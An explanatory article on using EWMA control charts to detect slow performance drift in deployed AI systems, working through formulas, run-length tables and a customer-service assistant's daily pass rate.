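# EWMA control charts for detecting performance drift in AI systems

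## Control charts and the problem of slow decline

A control chart plots a measurement over time against the range expected when nothing is wrong. Engineers developed it in the 1920s to catch faults in factory production, and people who run AI systems now use it to detect when a system's performance has begun to decline. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is designed to detect small, lasting changes. It plots a running average that gives the most weight to recent results, and it signals when that average crosses a limit.

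Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. Every day the staff grade 225 of its answers as pass or fail, and normally 90% pass. The daily figure varies because each day brings different questions. With 225 answers, chance alone gives it a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 percentage points. If the assistant's true pass rate slips to 88%, failures rise by a fifth, from an average of 22.5 a day to 27. Nobody can detect this from a single day's figure, because nearly one day in five was at 88% or lower before the slip, and nearly one in five still reaches 90% after it.

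The evidence of a slow decline is spread over many days. An average of 25 daily figures has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so a fall of 2 points is obvious. It is hard to use the accumulated data without waiting 25 days for each decision or raising a false alarm whenever chance produces a bad week.

### Ordinary variation and special causes

A control chart has a centre line, which is the average of the measurement when all is well, and control limits above and below it. For the assistant, the centre line is 90%, and limits three standard deviations away fall at 84% and 96%. Each point on the chart summarises one sample. *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*, in the SAS statistics manual, gives the example of the share of faulty items in a sample of 100. A daily pass rate is also a proportion of this kind.

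The user estimates the centre line and the spread from a baseline period, when the system was working normally (Phase I in the quality-control literature). In the monitoring period that follows (Phase II), the user compares each new point with fixed limits. If the system was already getting worse during the baseline period, that decline will count as normal.

The control limits describe how the system behaves, which may differ from what its owner wants. If a company needs a 95% pass rate and its assistant stays steady at 90%, a control chart won't flag the shortfall.

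Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who invented the control chart, explained the idea behind its limits using handwriting. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asked the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly and try to make every copy alike. Nobody can, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and there are other causes that no one could list. Still, one person's letters can be told apart from another's, because each person's writing varies within its own range. A controlled quality therefore still varies, and Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience can be used to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

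Statisticians say that this expected variation has common causes. A special cause comes from outside the usual pattern and can be found and removed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction from manufacturing to medical AI. For the assistant, the daily mix of easy and hard questions is a common cause, while a corrupted document index is a special cause. Mistaking either kind for the other causes problems. A team that rewrites the assistant's instructions after every bad day is reacting to noise, and Bell's engineers had already learned that constantly readjusting a process makes its output more variable.

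A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a special cause, but a process can also change while every point stays inside them. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of 30 points within the limits, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last 5 below it. The process has probably changed in that case.

### How long until the chart signals

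Statisticians judge a control chart by its run length, the number of points plotted until it signals. Run length varies by chance, so they use averages. ARL0 is the average run length when nothing has changed, or the average wait for a false alarm. ARL1 is the average run length after a change of a stated size, or the average delay in detecting that change. A good chart has a high ARL0 and a low ARL1.

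The Shewhart chart, the original control chart, tests each point on its own, usually against limits of three standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and nothing has changed, a point falls outside those limits with probability 0.0027. ARL0, the average number of points until a false alarm, is one divided by that probability, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives as 370.4. A chart with one point a day therefore gives about one false alarm a year. The waiting times vary widely because they follow a geometric distribution, like the number of dice rolls until a six. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 24% within the first 100 points and 50% within the first 257.

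For the assistant's slip from 90% to 88%, a shift of exactly one standard deviation, the same calculation gives an ARL1 of about 44 days. In practice the signal comes a week or more sooner, because the spread of a pass rate widens slightly as the rate falls. Over 44 days, the graded sample alone would contain about 200 more failures than usual.

Tightening the limits to two standard deviations would catch the slip in about 6 days on average, but it would also produce a false alarm every 22 days, and staff who investigate false alarms that often soon stop investigating. JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* attributes the choice of three standard deviations to Shewhart, who found that it balanced missed changes against false alarms.

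*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) shows how slowly the Shewhart chart detects small changes. Lucas and Saccucci computed run lengths for limits of 3.09 standard deviations, slightly wider than usual, so that ARL0 was 500 points. The first column below converts their shifts into the assistant's pass rate, assuming the daily spread stays at 2 percentage points.

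| True pass rate | Shift in standard deviations | Average days until a Shewhart chart signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (no change) | 0 | 500 |
| 89.5% | 0.25 | 374 |
| 89% | 0.5 | 201 |
| 88% | 1 | 54.6 |
| 86% | 2 | 7.3 |
| 84% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 82% | 4 | 1.2 |

A collapse to 82% shows up almost at once, but a fall to 89% takes more than half a year to detect. With the same ARL0 of 500, an EWMA chart that gives the newest observation a quarter of the weight detects the one-standard-deviation shift in about 11 points instead of 55. These figures assume independent, normally distributed observations and a mean that jumps once and then stays constant. A gradual decline starts out smaller than its final size, so the delay counted from its first day will be longer than the table shows.

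### From telephone parts to moving averages

Shewhart described the control chart in an internal memorandum in 1924. Bell needed reliable telephone equipment, much of which was underground and expensive to dig up, and the chart was well suited to detecting large, sudden faults in mass production. The table shows its weakness. In lecture slides on process control, Bourazas says the Shewhart chart uses only the current observation and so ignores useful information from the recent past.

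E. S. Page addressed this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of deviations and signals when the total grows too large. In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed the chart now called EWMA. He called it a geometric moving average because the weight on each older observation shrinks by a constant factor, like the terms of a geometric series. Roberts estimated the run lengths by simulation and published them as nomograms, printed scales for reading off the value for a given design.

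For most of the next three decades, as Lucas and Saccucci recount, quality-control analysts rarely used the EWMA chart, although forecasters knew the same average well. Better methods for calculating run lengths were part of what changed in the late 1980s. Robinson and Ho had published numerical approximations in 1978, but these were inaccurate when the newest observation carried little weight, which is the setting that matters most for detecting small shifts. J. S. Hunter made the practical case for the chart in 1986. Crowder calculated run lengths in 1987 by solving integral equations, and Lucas and Saccucci calculated them by treating the moving average as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Their tables let an engineer choose a false-alarm rate and then look up the settings that would produce it.

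The EWMA chart has since become common enough to have an international standard. *Control charts*, the entry for that standard at Senegal's standards body, ASN, lists conditions that make the chart worth using, including slow production, expensive testing, safety risks, and a need to detect minor or moderate shifts. An AI system whose answers need expert grading meets several of these conditions.

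### What can drift

Performance drift is a change over time in how well a deployed system does its task. The assistant's decline to 88% is performance drift regardless of its cause.

Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs a system receives. For example, the assistant gets more questions about customs duties after the company starts selling in a new country. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and the correct output. If the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers still ask the same question, but the old answer is now wrong.

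Data drift is the easier of these to watch for, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answers. Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, built a monitor for the images that reach a radiology model. In simulation, it detected a switch from adult to children's chest X-rays within a day. But such an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed. The model may still handle the new inputs well, and the correct answers can change while the inputs look the same.

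Hospital records tend to change slowly and in several ways at once. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to an investigation by STAT News, describes models that imitate commercial systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade of data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Spread evenly, the decline is about 0.02 a year, which is easy to miss in noisy monthly results. Because the model was a replica, the figure illustrates slow decline more than it measures the performance of any product in use.

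Language models can also change in a way that is neither data drift nor concept drift. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't control it. The supplier may replace the model without changing its name, or alter the serving software, for instance its numerical precision or default settings. The customers' questions and the right answers stay the same, so a monitor on the inputs won't detect the change. *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a Scientific American article from the era of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, quotes James Zou of Stanford University on how hard it was to say whether either model was improving or declining in general, and notes that OpenAI had not released benchmark data for every update. Even with that data, the company would have to measure performance on its own task, because an update can raise the average score on public tests and still lower the pass rate on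 the company's refund questions.

### The 2022 study of ageing models

The most familiar figure on performance drift, that 91% of models get worse with age, comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues' *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They applied four standard kinds of model (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network) to each of 32 datasets, which covered temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at 4 outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 shares. The 91% is a share of the resulting 128 pairs of model and dataset.

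To imitate deployment, the researchers picked a random date for each trial, trained the model on the previous year of data, and tested it without retraining on data from a random later time. They ran 20,000 such trials and divided the model's mean squared error at the later time by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means that the error has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled. They defined degradation as a rise in this ratio as the model aged. The paper doesn't state how large a rise had to be for a pair to count among the 91%, so that figure measures how common decline was but not how serious it was.

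Every model began with good predictions, and the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes, so sudden shocks can't explain the result. Data that gradually became harder to predict still could. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle point out in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that when accuracy falls over time, the model may be failing to adapt or the task itself may have become more difficult. Random starting dates reduce this problem but don't remove it, because older models still tend to face later data. In the share-price data, for example, if a price doubles, a forecast that is just as good in percentage terms has four times the squared error in dollars. The 91% figure also covers only models that predict quantities and are never retrained, and the study did not include language models.

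The study's findings about how models decline are more useful for monitoring than its headline figure. On one dataset, the neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. Vela and colleagues concluded that drift in the data (they use "concept drift" for any such change) cannot by itself explain model failures and cannot be the only trigger for retraining. They recommended measuring the error itself as often as possible. Some models' errors rose and fell with the seasons, and anyone using a baseline period of a few months would mistake these swings for a decline or an improvement. Other models kept a steady median error while the gap between their better and worse results widened. A chart of average error can miss this widening, so detecting it requires a second chart that tracks the spread.

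## How an EWMA chart is computed

Starting an EWMA chart requires four numbers: the baseline mean and standard deviation of the measure, the weight λ, and the limit multiplier L. After that, updating the chart with each new result takes one line of arithmetic.

The customer-service assistant from the earlier example now has 400 graded conversations a day and a baseline pass rate of 0.90. Each conversation is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The daily pass rate is the average of 400 scores. If the conversations are independent, its standard deviation σ is 0.3/√400 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The chart uses a weight of λ = 0.2 and L = 2.962, the value Lucas and Saccucci calculated to give an ARL0 of 500 points at that weight.

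### The running average

Write x_t for the pass rate on day t and z_t for the EWMA after that day. The rule is

z_t = λx_t + (1−λ)z_(t−1)

and the starting value z_0 is the baseline mean. If 88.5% of conversations pass on day 1, then z_1 = 0.2 × 0.885 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.897. If 90.75% pass on day 2, then z_2 = 0.2 × 0.9075 + 0.8 × 0.897 = 0.8991. The calculation uses only the new result and the previous EWMA, so nobody has to keep the older results.

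After a day without data, the EWMA can restart from the target value or continue from its last value. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* describes both options. If the graders take Sundays off, continuing is better, because restarting every Monday would discard the accumulated evidence of a slow decline.

SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the same rule in another form:

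z_t = z_(t−1) + λ(x_t − z_(t−1))

The previous EWMA acts as a forecast of today's result, and the new EWMA moves by a fraction λ of the forecast error. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, interprets λ as the part of the error that the forecaster attributes to a real change in level rather than a one-off event. The EWMA would never change at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 it equals the latest result and the chart becomes a Shewhart chart.

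To see how much each past day counts, substitute the rule for z_(t−1) into the rule for z_t, then do the same for z_(t−2), and so on back to the start:

z_t = λx_t + λ(1−λ)x_(t−1) + λ(1−λ)²x_(t−2) + … + λ(1−λ)^(t−1)x_1 + (1−λ)^t z_0

A result that is j days old has weight λ(1−λ)^j. For λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and so on. The latest five results account for 67% of the weight and the latest ten for 89%. The starting value has the remaining 11% after ten days and about 1% after twenty. All the weights add up to 1, so if the assistant's true pass rate stays at 0.90, the expected EWMA stays there too.

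The mean age of the data, counting today's result as age 0, follows from the rule. A share λ of the average has age 0, and the other 1−λ is yesterday's average, now a day older. If the mean age has settled at A, then A = (1−λ)(A + 1), which gives

A = (1−λ)/λ

For λ = 0.2 this is 4 days. A simple average of the last nine days has the same mean age. (Nau counts the newest result as one period old, so his ages are one higher.)

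### From the variance to the limits

The limits depend on how far the EWMA strays by chance. If the daily results are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of a weighted sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The baseline mean is a fixed number and adds nothing. So

Var(z_t) = σ²λ²[1 + (1−λ)² + (1−λ)⁴ + … + (1−λ)^(2(t−1))]

The bracket is a geometric series with ratio (1−λ)², and its sum is [1 − (1−λ)^(2t)] / [1 − (1−λ)²]. The denominator simplifies to λ(2−λ), which leaves

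Var(z_t) = σ² · λ/(2−λ) · [1 − (1−λ)^(2t)]

The control limits lie L standard deviations of the EWMA on either side of the baseline mean μ_0:

μ_0 ± Lσ√( λ/(2−λ) · [1 − (1−λ)^(2t)] )

As t grows, the last bracket approaches 1 and the limits become constant. In the example, λ/(2−λ) = 0.2/1.8 = 1/9, so the long-run standard deviation of the EWMA is a third of σ, or 0.005. A simple nine-day average has the same standard deviation. The long-run limits are 0.90 ± 2.962 × 0.005, or about 0.885 and 0.915.

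*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) states that the formulas for the mean and standard deviation of the EWMA are the same whatever the distribution of the data. The false-alarm rate for a given L does depend on the distribution. The derivation also requires independent data, so correlation between one day's results and the next makes the variance formula wrong.

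### Limits that widen at the start

On day 1 the EWMA is four-fifths baseline mean and one-fifth data, so it stays close to the baseline. Its standard deviation is λσ = 0.003, and the exact lower limit is 0.891. The limit then falls to 0.889 on day 2, 0.886 on day 5 and 0.8853 on day 10, close to its final value of 0.8852.

Many charts use the constant limits from the first day because they are simpler. These charts take longer to detect a problem that exists at the start, such as a fault in a newly released version of the assistant. If the true rate is 0.88 from day 1, the expected EWMA crosses the exact limit on day 6 and the constant limit on day 7.

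The difference is greater with a smaller weight. At λ = 0.05, the exact limits are at 31% of their final width on day 1 and 80% on day 10. Steiner calculated run lengths for the exact limits in 1999 and found that they make the chart substantially more sensitive to early shifts, especially when the weight is small. However, with L unchanged, narrower early limits can only add false alarms, so ARL0 is slightly below 500.

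ISO's *Statistical Methods in Process Management* (2014), a draft of the international standard, strongly recommends the exact limits. In *The exponentiated exponentially weighted moving average control chart*, Alevizakos, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) report Steiner's advice to use exact limits if there is evidence that a shift occurs at the start, and constant limits if the process is likely to run normally for some time first. Exact limits are a sensible default for software that computes the limits automatically, since exact and constant limits become indistinguishable within a few weeks at λ = 0.2.

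### One limit or two

A chart with both limits signals improvements as well as declines. An unexpected rise in the pass rate is worth investigating, because the graders may have become lenient or difficult customers may have left. A team that cares only about decline can drop the upper limit. This roughly halves the number of false alarms, or lets the team move the lower limit closer to the centre while keeping the original number of false alarms.

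When a chart tracks an error measure, an increase is the harmful change. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) monitor models that predict quantities such as electricity prices. They chart the average of the largest absolute prediction errors and the logarithm of the errors' variance, each with an upper limit.

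Removing a limit doesn't change the running average, so a good spell can still delay the detection of a later fall. Suppose the assistant's EWMA has drifted by luck up to 0.915 when the true rate drops to 0.88. The expected path then takes 9 days to reach the lower limit instead of 7. Lucas and Saccucci calculated this worst case for a chart with λ = 0.133. The average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift rose from 10.1 points to 13.3, though they considered the situation highly unlikely. One remedy is to cap the EWMA at the baseline mean, so that z_t is the smaller of μ_0 and λx_t + (1−λ)z_(t−1). The cap changes the run lengths, so the chart needs its own value of L.

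### A sudden fall

Suppose the true pass rate drops from 0.90 to 0.88 overnight, after the limits have settled, and stays there. Starting from an EWMA at the centre line, the expected value t days into the change is

0.90 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.8^t)

This gives an expected EWMA of 0.896 after one day and 0.890 after three. On day 6 it is 0.88524, just above the lower limit of 0.88519, and on day 7 it falls below the limit to 0.8842.

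A Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits signals when a single day's rate falls below 0.90 − 3 × 0.015 = 0.855. If the true rate drops to 0.88, the daily standard deviation rises slightly to 0.0162, and the normal approximation gives a 6.2% chance of a signal each day. The chart therefore takes about 16 days on average to signal.

The 16 days is an average run length, however, while day 7 is when the *expected* EWMA crosses the limit. An actual EWMA varies around its expected path and may cross earlier or later. For a fall to 0.88875, three-quarters of a standard deviation, the expected path levels off above the limit and never crosses it. The chart still detects the fall, after 18.2 points on average according to Lucas and Saccucci's tables, because chance variation eventually takes the EWMA below the limit. For a fall of one standard deviation, the expected path crosses on day 20, but the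 average run length is 10.5.

The fall to 0.88 is 1.33 standard deviations. The tables give an average run length of 10.5 points for a shift of 1 standard deviation and 5.5 for a shift of 1.5, so it is around 7 here as well, which is a coincidence. The day of crossing is dependable only as a day by which more than half of all such charts will have signalled. On that day the EWMA has at least an even chance of being beyond the limit (again by the normal approximation), and it may have crossed earlier.

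### A steady decline

If the true rate falls by b = 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) a day, it is bt below the baseline on day t. The EWMA lags behind the true rate because its average includes earlier days, when performance was better.

Call the expected lag e_t, the true fall minus the expected fall in the EWMA. Each day the true fall grows by b, and the EWMA then closes a fraction λ of the gap. This gives e_t = (1−λ)(e_(t−1) + b), starting from e_0 = 0. The solution is

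e_t = b · ((1−λ)/λ) · (1 − (1−λ)^t)

and subtracting it from bt gives the expected deviation of the EWMA from the baseline:

b[t − ((1−λ)/λ)(1 − (1−λ)^t)]

After the first couple of weeks, the EWMA lags performance by roughly (1−λ)/λ days, the mean age of its data. With λ = 0.2, the lag is 4 days, or 0.4 percentage points when performance drifts by 0.1 points a day.

The expected path crosses the limit when the expression in square brackets exceeds 14.81, since the limit is 0.01481 below the centre. The expression is 14.07 on day 18 and 15.06 on day 19, so the crossing comes on day 19, when the EWMA is at 0.885 and true performance is already at 0.881. At a tenth of a point a day, performance takes almost 15 days to fall by 0.01481, and the EWMA's lag adds the other 4. On a Shewhart chart, the expected daily rate would reach the limit of 0.855 only on day 45, although an unusually bad day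 would probably trigger a signal well before that.

*Exponential Smoothing*, a University of Texas teaching page on forecasting, notes that a smaller weight means a longer lag behind a trend. That is a disadvantage in forecasting, but on a control chart a smaller weight also brings the limits closer to the centre. With λ = 0.1, the lag approaches 9 days, but the limit is only 0.0097 below the centre when L = 2.814, which again gives an ARL0 of 500. The expected path crosses the limit on day 18, a day earlier than with λ = 0.2.

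### Reading the chart

Lucas and Saccucci illustrate the method with 19 simulated observations, the first ten in control and the rest shifted by about one standard deviation. The table below reverses the signs of the first 16, so that the shift is a decrease, and converts them to passes out of 400 conversations, rounded to whole numbers. The assistant's true pass rate is 0.90 through day 10 and about 0.885 from day 11. The chart uses λ = 0.2 and the exact lower limit.

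| Day | Passed, of 400 | Pass rate | EWMA | Lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 354 | 0.8850 | 0.8970 | 0.8911 |
| 2 | 363 | 0.9075 | 0.8991 | 0.8886 |
| 3 | 360 | 0.9000 | 0.8993 | 0.8873 |
| 4 | 365 | 0.9125 | 0.9019 | 0.8865 |
| 5 | 365 | 0.9125 | 0.9040 | 0.8860 |
| 6 | 367 | 0.9175 | 0.9067 | 0.8857 |
| 7 | 351 | 0.8775 | 0.9009 | 0.8855 |
| 8 | 364 | 0.9100 | 0.9027 | 0.8854 |
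| 9 | 354 | 0.8850 | 0.8992 | 0.8853 |
| 10 | 365 | 0.9125 | 0.9018 | 0.8853 |
| 11 | 353 | 0.8825 | 0.8980 | 0.8852 |
| 12 | 357 | 0.8925 | 0.8969 | 0.8852 |
| 13 | 344 | 0.8600 | 0.8895 | 0.8852 |
| 14 | 356 | 0.8900 | 0.8896 | 0.8852 |
| 15 | 353 | 0.8825 | 0.8882 | 0.8852 |
| 16 | 348 | 0.8700 | 0.8845 | 0.8852 |

The chart signals on day 16, the sixth day after the change. No single day falls below the Shewhart limit of 0.855. The lowest is day 13, at 0.86, and most days after the change would look like ordinary bad days.

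Although the true rate didn't change, the EWMA rises five times in a row from day 1 to day 6, which looks like an improvement. It is back near the centre by day 7. Runs like this are normal on an EWMA chart because neighbouring points share most of their data. With λ = 0.2 and independent results, the correlation between consecutive points settles at 0.8. Minitab's *Overview for EWMA Chart* describes a healthy chart as one whose points vary randomly around the centre line with no trends, but a reader who takes that literally will mistake normal runs for problems. Rules of thumb about long runs on one side of the centre suit a chart of the raw results, not an EWMA chart.

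A trend inside the limits is a reason to keep watching, and its distance from the centre matters more than the number of steps in it. The EWMA peaked on day 6 at 1.4 of its own standard deviations above the centre, then fell to 2.1 below by day 13 and 3.1 below on day 16. A return to the centre means that recent results have on average been normal again, but it doesn't rule out an earlier fault, since one that lasted two days and then went away would produce the same pattern.

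The raw results should stay visible alongside the EWMA because they help to distinguish a lasting decline from one very bad day, either of which can cause a signal. If the EWMA is at the centre line, a single day's result below about 0.826 is enough to push it below the lower limit. JMP's *Overview of the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2025) describes software that pairs every EWMA chart with a chart of the unsmoothed values.

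Under the ISO draft, the EWMA restarts from its initial value, without the earlier results, once someone has dealt with the cause of a signal. Otherwise the bad days would stay in the average. If the assistant were back at 0.90 from day 17, an EWMA continued from 0.8845 would still be expected to be about half a percentage point too low five days later.

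## Choosing the weight and the limits

The chart for the customer-service assistant used λ = 0.2 and L = 2.962, which gives an ARL0 of 500. Many other pairs give the same ARL0 but differ in how quickly they detect a decline, and the best pair depends on the size of the decline. To choose between them, a team needs a way to calculate ARL0 and ARL1 from λ and L.

### Calculating the run lengths

A Shewhart chart's average run length is one divided by the probability of a signal. That formula doesn't work for an EWMA chart, because the probability of a signal tomorrow depends on today's EWMA.

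Crowder wrote this dependence as an integral equation. Measure everything in standard deviations of a daily result, with the baseline mean at 0. The constant limits then lie at −h and h, where h = L√(λ/(2−λ)). Let N(u) be the average number of further points until a signal when the EWMA is now at u. Then

N(u) = 1 + ∫ N(y) · (1/λ) · f((y − (1−λ)u)/λ) dy, integrated from y = −h to y = h

where f is the probability density of a daily result. The 1 counts the next point. If that point takes the EWMA to a value y inside the limits, an average of N(y) more points follow, and if it takes the EWMA outside them, the run is over. The factor after N(y) is the probability density of a move from u to y. N(0) is ARL0 when f is centred on 0, and ARL1 when f is centred on the shifted mean.

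Because N appears on both sides, the usual approach is to replace the integral with a weighted sum over a few dozen values of y and solve the resulting linear equations. The SAS manual page *EWMAARL Function* describes a built-in function that uses Crowder's method, and warns that the algorithm is unstable for some settings.

The Markov chain method of Lucas and Saccucci gets to the same numbers with simpler arithmetic. Divide the region between the limits into cells, and treat the EWMA as if it always sat at the midpoint of its cell. With only three cells, the assistant's chart has a low cell (0.885 to 0.895), a middle cell (0.895 to 0.905) and a high cell (0.905 to 0.915). From the middle, the EWMA stays in the middle with probability 0.90014 and moves to one of the outer cells with probability 0.09986. From an outer cell, it returns to the middle with probability 0.16173, stays in an outer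 cell with probability 0.82765, and crosses a limit with probability 0.01062. If M and E are the average numbers of points until a signal from the middle and from an outer cell, then

M = 1 + 0.90014M + 0.09986E

E = 1 + 0.16173M + 0.82765E

The solution is M = 257, about half the true value of 500, because three cells are far too few. Lucas and Saccucci used between 51 and 83 cells and extrapolated to an infinite number. For any number of cells, the average run lengths are the entries of (I − R)⁻¹1, where R is the matrix of probabilities of moving between cells, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The same formula gives ARL1 when R is recalculated with the shifted mean.

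Crowder's integral becomes the Markov equations if N is constant within each cell. *A Comparison of the Markov Chain and the Integral Equation Approaches* examines both methods for EWMA and CUSUM charts. Collocation, which fits smooth curves to the unknown function, can be much more efficient. For an EWMA chart of variances, *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) reports that collocation with 50 terms was more accurate than a Markov chain with 500 cells, and took 1 second instead of 22. The Markov chain is still common, and *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses it for short production runs.

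Simulation needs no equations. A program generates in-control results, runs the chart until it signals, records the run length, and repeats this thousands of times. It can use real baseline data or simulated pass counts, so the results don't have to follow a normal distribution. The drawback is random error, which SigmaXL's *EWMA ARL*, a guide to a spreadsheet calculator, puts at about 10% for ARL0 with 1,000 repetitions, 3.2% with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000.

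Coding mistakes are another risk. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) describes how one group published wrong run lengths because its program left out a statement dealing with the lower limit. A quick check is to set λ = 1 and L = 3, which should give an ARL0 of about 370. Most users can call a library function instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, uses the xewma.arl function from the R package spc, which returns 465.5 for λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

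### How the weight affects detection

The table below gives average run lengths that Lucas and Saccucci calculated for two-sided charts with constant limits. They chose each L to make ARL0 equal to 500, so the charts differ only in how quickly they detect a shift. The pass rates are for the assistant with 400 graded conversations a day, where one standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points.

| Shift in σ | True pass rate | λ = 1 (Shewhart), L = 3.090 | λ = 0.5, L = 3.071 | λ = 0.2, L = 2.962 | λ = 0.1, L = 2.814 | λ = 0.05, L = 2.615 | λ = 0.03, L = 2.437 |
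| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 89.6% | 374 | 255 | 150 | 106 | 84.1 | 76.7 |
| 0.5 | 89.25% | 201 | 88.8 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| 0.75 | 88.9% | 103 | 35.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 88.5% | 54.6 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 1.5 | 87.75% | 17.9 | 6.53 | 5.50 | 6.09 | 7.12 | 8.08 |
| 2 | 87% | 7.26 | 3.63 | 3.74 | 4.36 | 5.23 | 5.99 |
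| 3 | 85.5% | 2.15 | 1.93 | 2.38 | 2.87 | 3.50 | 4.03 |

A smaller weight detects small shifts sooner but large shifts later. At λ = 0.05 the limits are only 0.42σ from the centre, so a lasting fall of 0.5σ will eventually take the expected EWMA past the lower limit. At λ = 0.2 the limits are 0.99σ from the centre, so after the same fall the chart signals only if chance variation carries the EWMA the remaining distance. A fall of 3σ will cross either limit within days, but the chart with the larger weight signals sooner because each bad day moves its EWMA further.

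For a shift of 1σ, every weight from 0.05 to 0.2 gives a delay of between 10 and 12 days. The choice of weight matters more at the ends of the table, and it matters more for small declines than for large ones when each delay is multiplied by the number of extra failures a day. A fall of 0.25σ adds 1.5 failures a day to the graded sample, or about 225 before a chart with λ = 0.2 signals and about 126 with λ = 0.05. A fall of 3σ adds 18 a day, but the totals are only 43 and 63, respectively. A team that doesn't know what size of decline to expect therefore has some reason to prefer a smaller weight.

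Comparisons like these are fair only if L changes with λ. SAS's *Constructing EWMA Charts* lists L = 3 as the software's default. With L fixed at 3, the document's table gives an ARL0 of 370 at λ = 1, 503 at λ = 0.25, 842 at λ = 0.1 and 1,384 at λ = 0.05. Someone who lowers the weight to catch small declines sooner but leaves L at 3 loses part of that gain in speed. At λ = 0.05, the delay for a 1σ shift is 13.5 points with L = 3, compared with 11.4 in the table above.

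The delays are also calculated as if the shift begins on the chart's first day, with the EWMA at the centre line. Statisticians call these zero-state run lengths. Most declines begin later, when the EWMA has already moved slightly off the centre line, and the delay is then called a steady-state run length. The difference is slight for an ordinary EWMA chart. At λ = 0.2 and a 1σ shift, Lucas and Saccucci calculated 10.3 points in the steady state and 10.5 in the zero state.

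The difference can be large for more elaborate charts. A double EWMA chart, for instance, smooths the results twice, which can give older results more weight than newer ones. Knoth and colleagues found that papers recommending such charts usually tested only shifts that were present from the start of monitoring, or compared the new chart with a poorly chosen alternative. They also examined charts that signal only after two consecutive EWMA values pass a narrower limit. An ordinary EWMA chart with λ = 0.44 detected every shift they considered faster than a chart of this kind with λ = 0.5.

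### Choosing a pair

Lucas and Saccucci recommend choosing an ARL0 and the shift that the chart should detect quickly, then looking up the weight and limit that give the smallest ARL1 for that shift. They also recommend checking the delays for other shifts, in case the chart is too slow for some of them. Crowder published plots from which a user can read the best weight and the matching limit.

The chart should be designed to detect the smallest decline that would justify action. Suppose the company decides that this is a fall from 90% to 88.5%, or six more failures a day in the graded sample. The standard deviation of the daily rate is 0.015, so this is a shift of one standard deviation. If the company can tolerate a false alarm every 500 days on average, the best weights are between 0.12 and 0.15, with L between 2.858 and 2.907, and the average delay is 10.2 days. The pair already in use,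 λ = 0.2 and L = 2.962, has an average delay of 10.5 days, so there is no good reason to change it.

The best weight would change if the chart had to detect a smaller or larger fall. If a fall to 89.25% already matters, the best weight is 0.05 with L = 2.616, and the average delay is 28.7 days instead of 41.8. If only a fall to 87% matters, the best weight is about 0.36, but it shortens the average delay by less than a quarter of a day compared with λ = 0.2.

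These figures are for charts with both limits. A team that drops the upper limit can start from a two-sided design with a lower ARL0. The best two-sided design for a 1σ shift at an ARL0 of 300 has an L of about 2.72 and a delay of 9.1 days. Removing its upper limit raises the ARL0 to about 600.

The sample size usually has more effect than the choice of λ. With 100 graded conversations a day instead of 400, the daily standard deviation doubles to 3 points, so the same fall to 88.5% is a shift of only 0.5σ, and the best chart takes 28.7 days to detect it. With 1,600 a day, the fall is a shift of 2σ, and the best chart takes 3.5 days. A larger sample helps less if the true rate varies from day to day, as Lucas and Saccucci point out for chemical processes. If the daily mix of questions adds a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard deviation with 1,600 conversations is 1.25 points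 instead of 0.75.

Plotting more often doesn't help much. The team could split each day's 400 conversations into four batches of 100 and plot four points a day. To keep the same number of false alarms per year, the chart would need an ARL0 of 2,000 batches. The best design detects the fall to 88.5% in 40.1 batches, or 10.0 days, almost the same as before.

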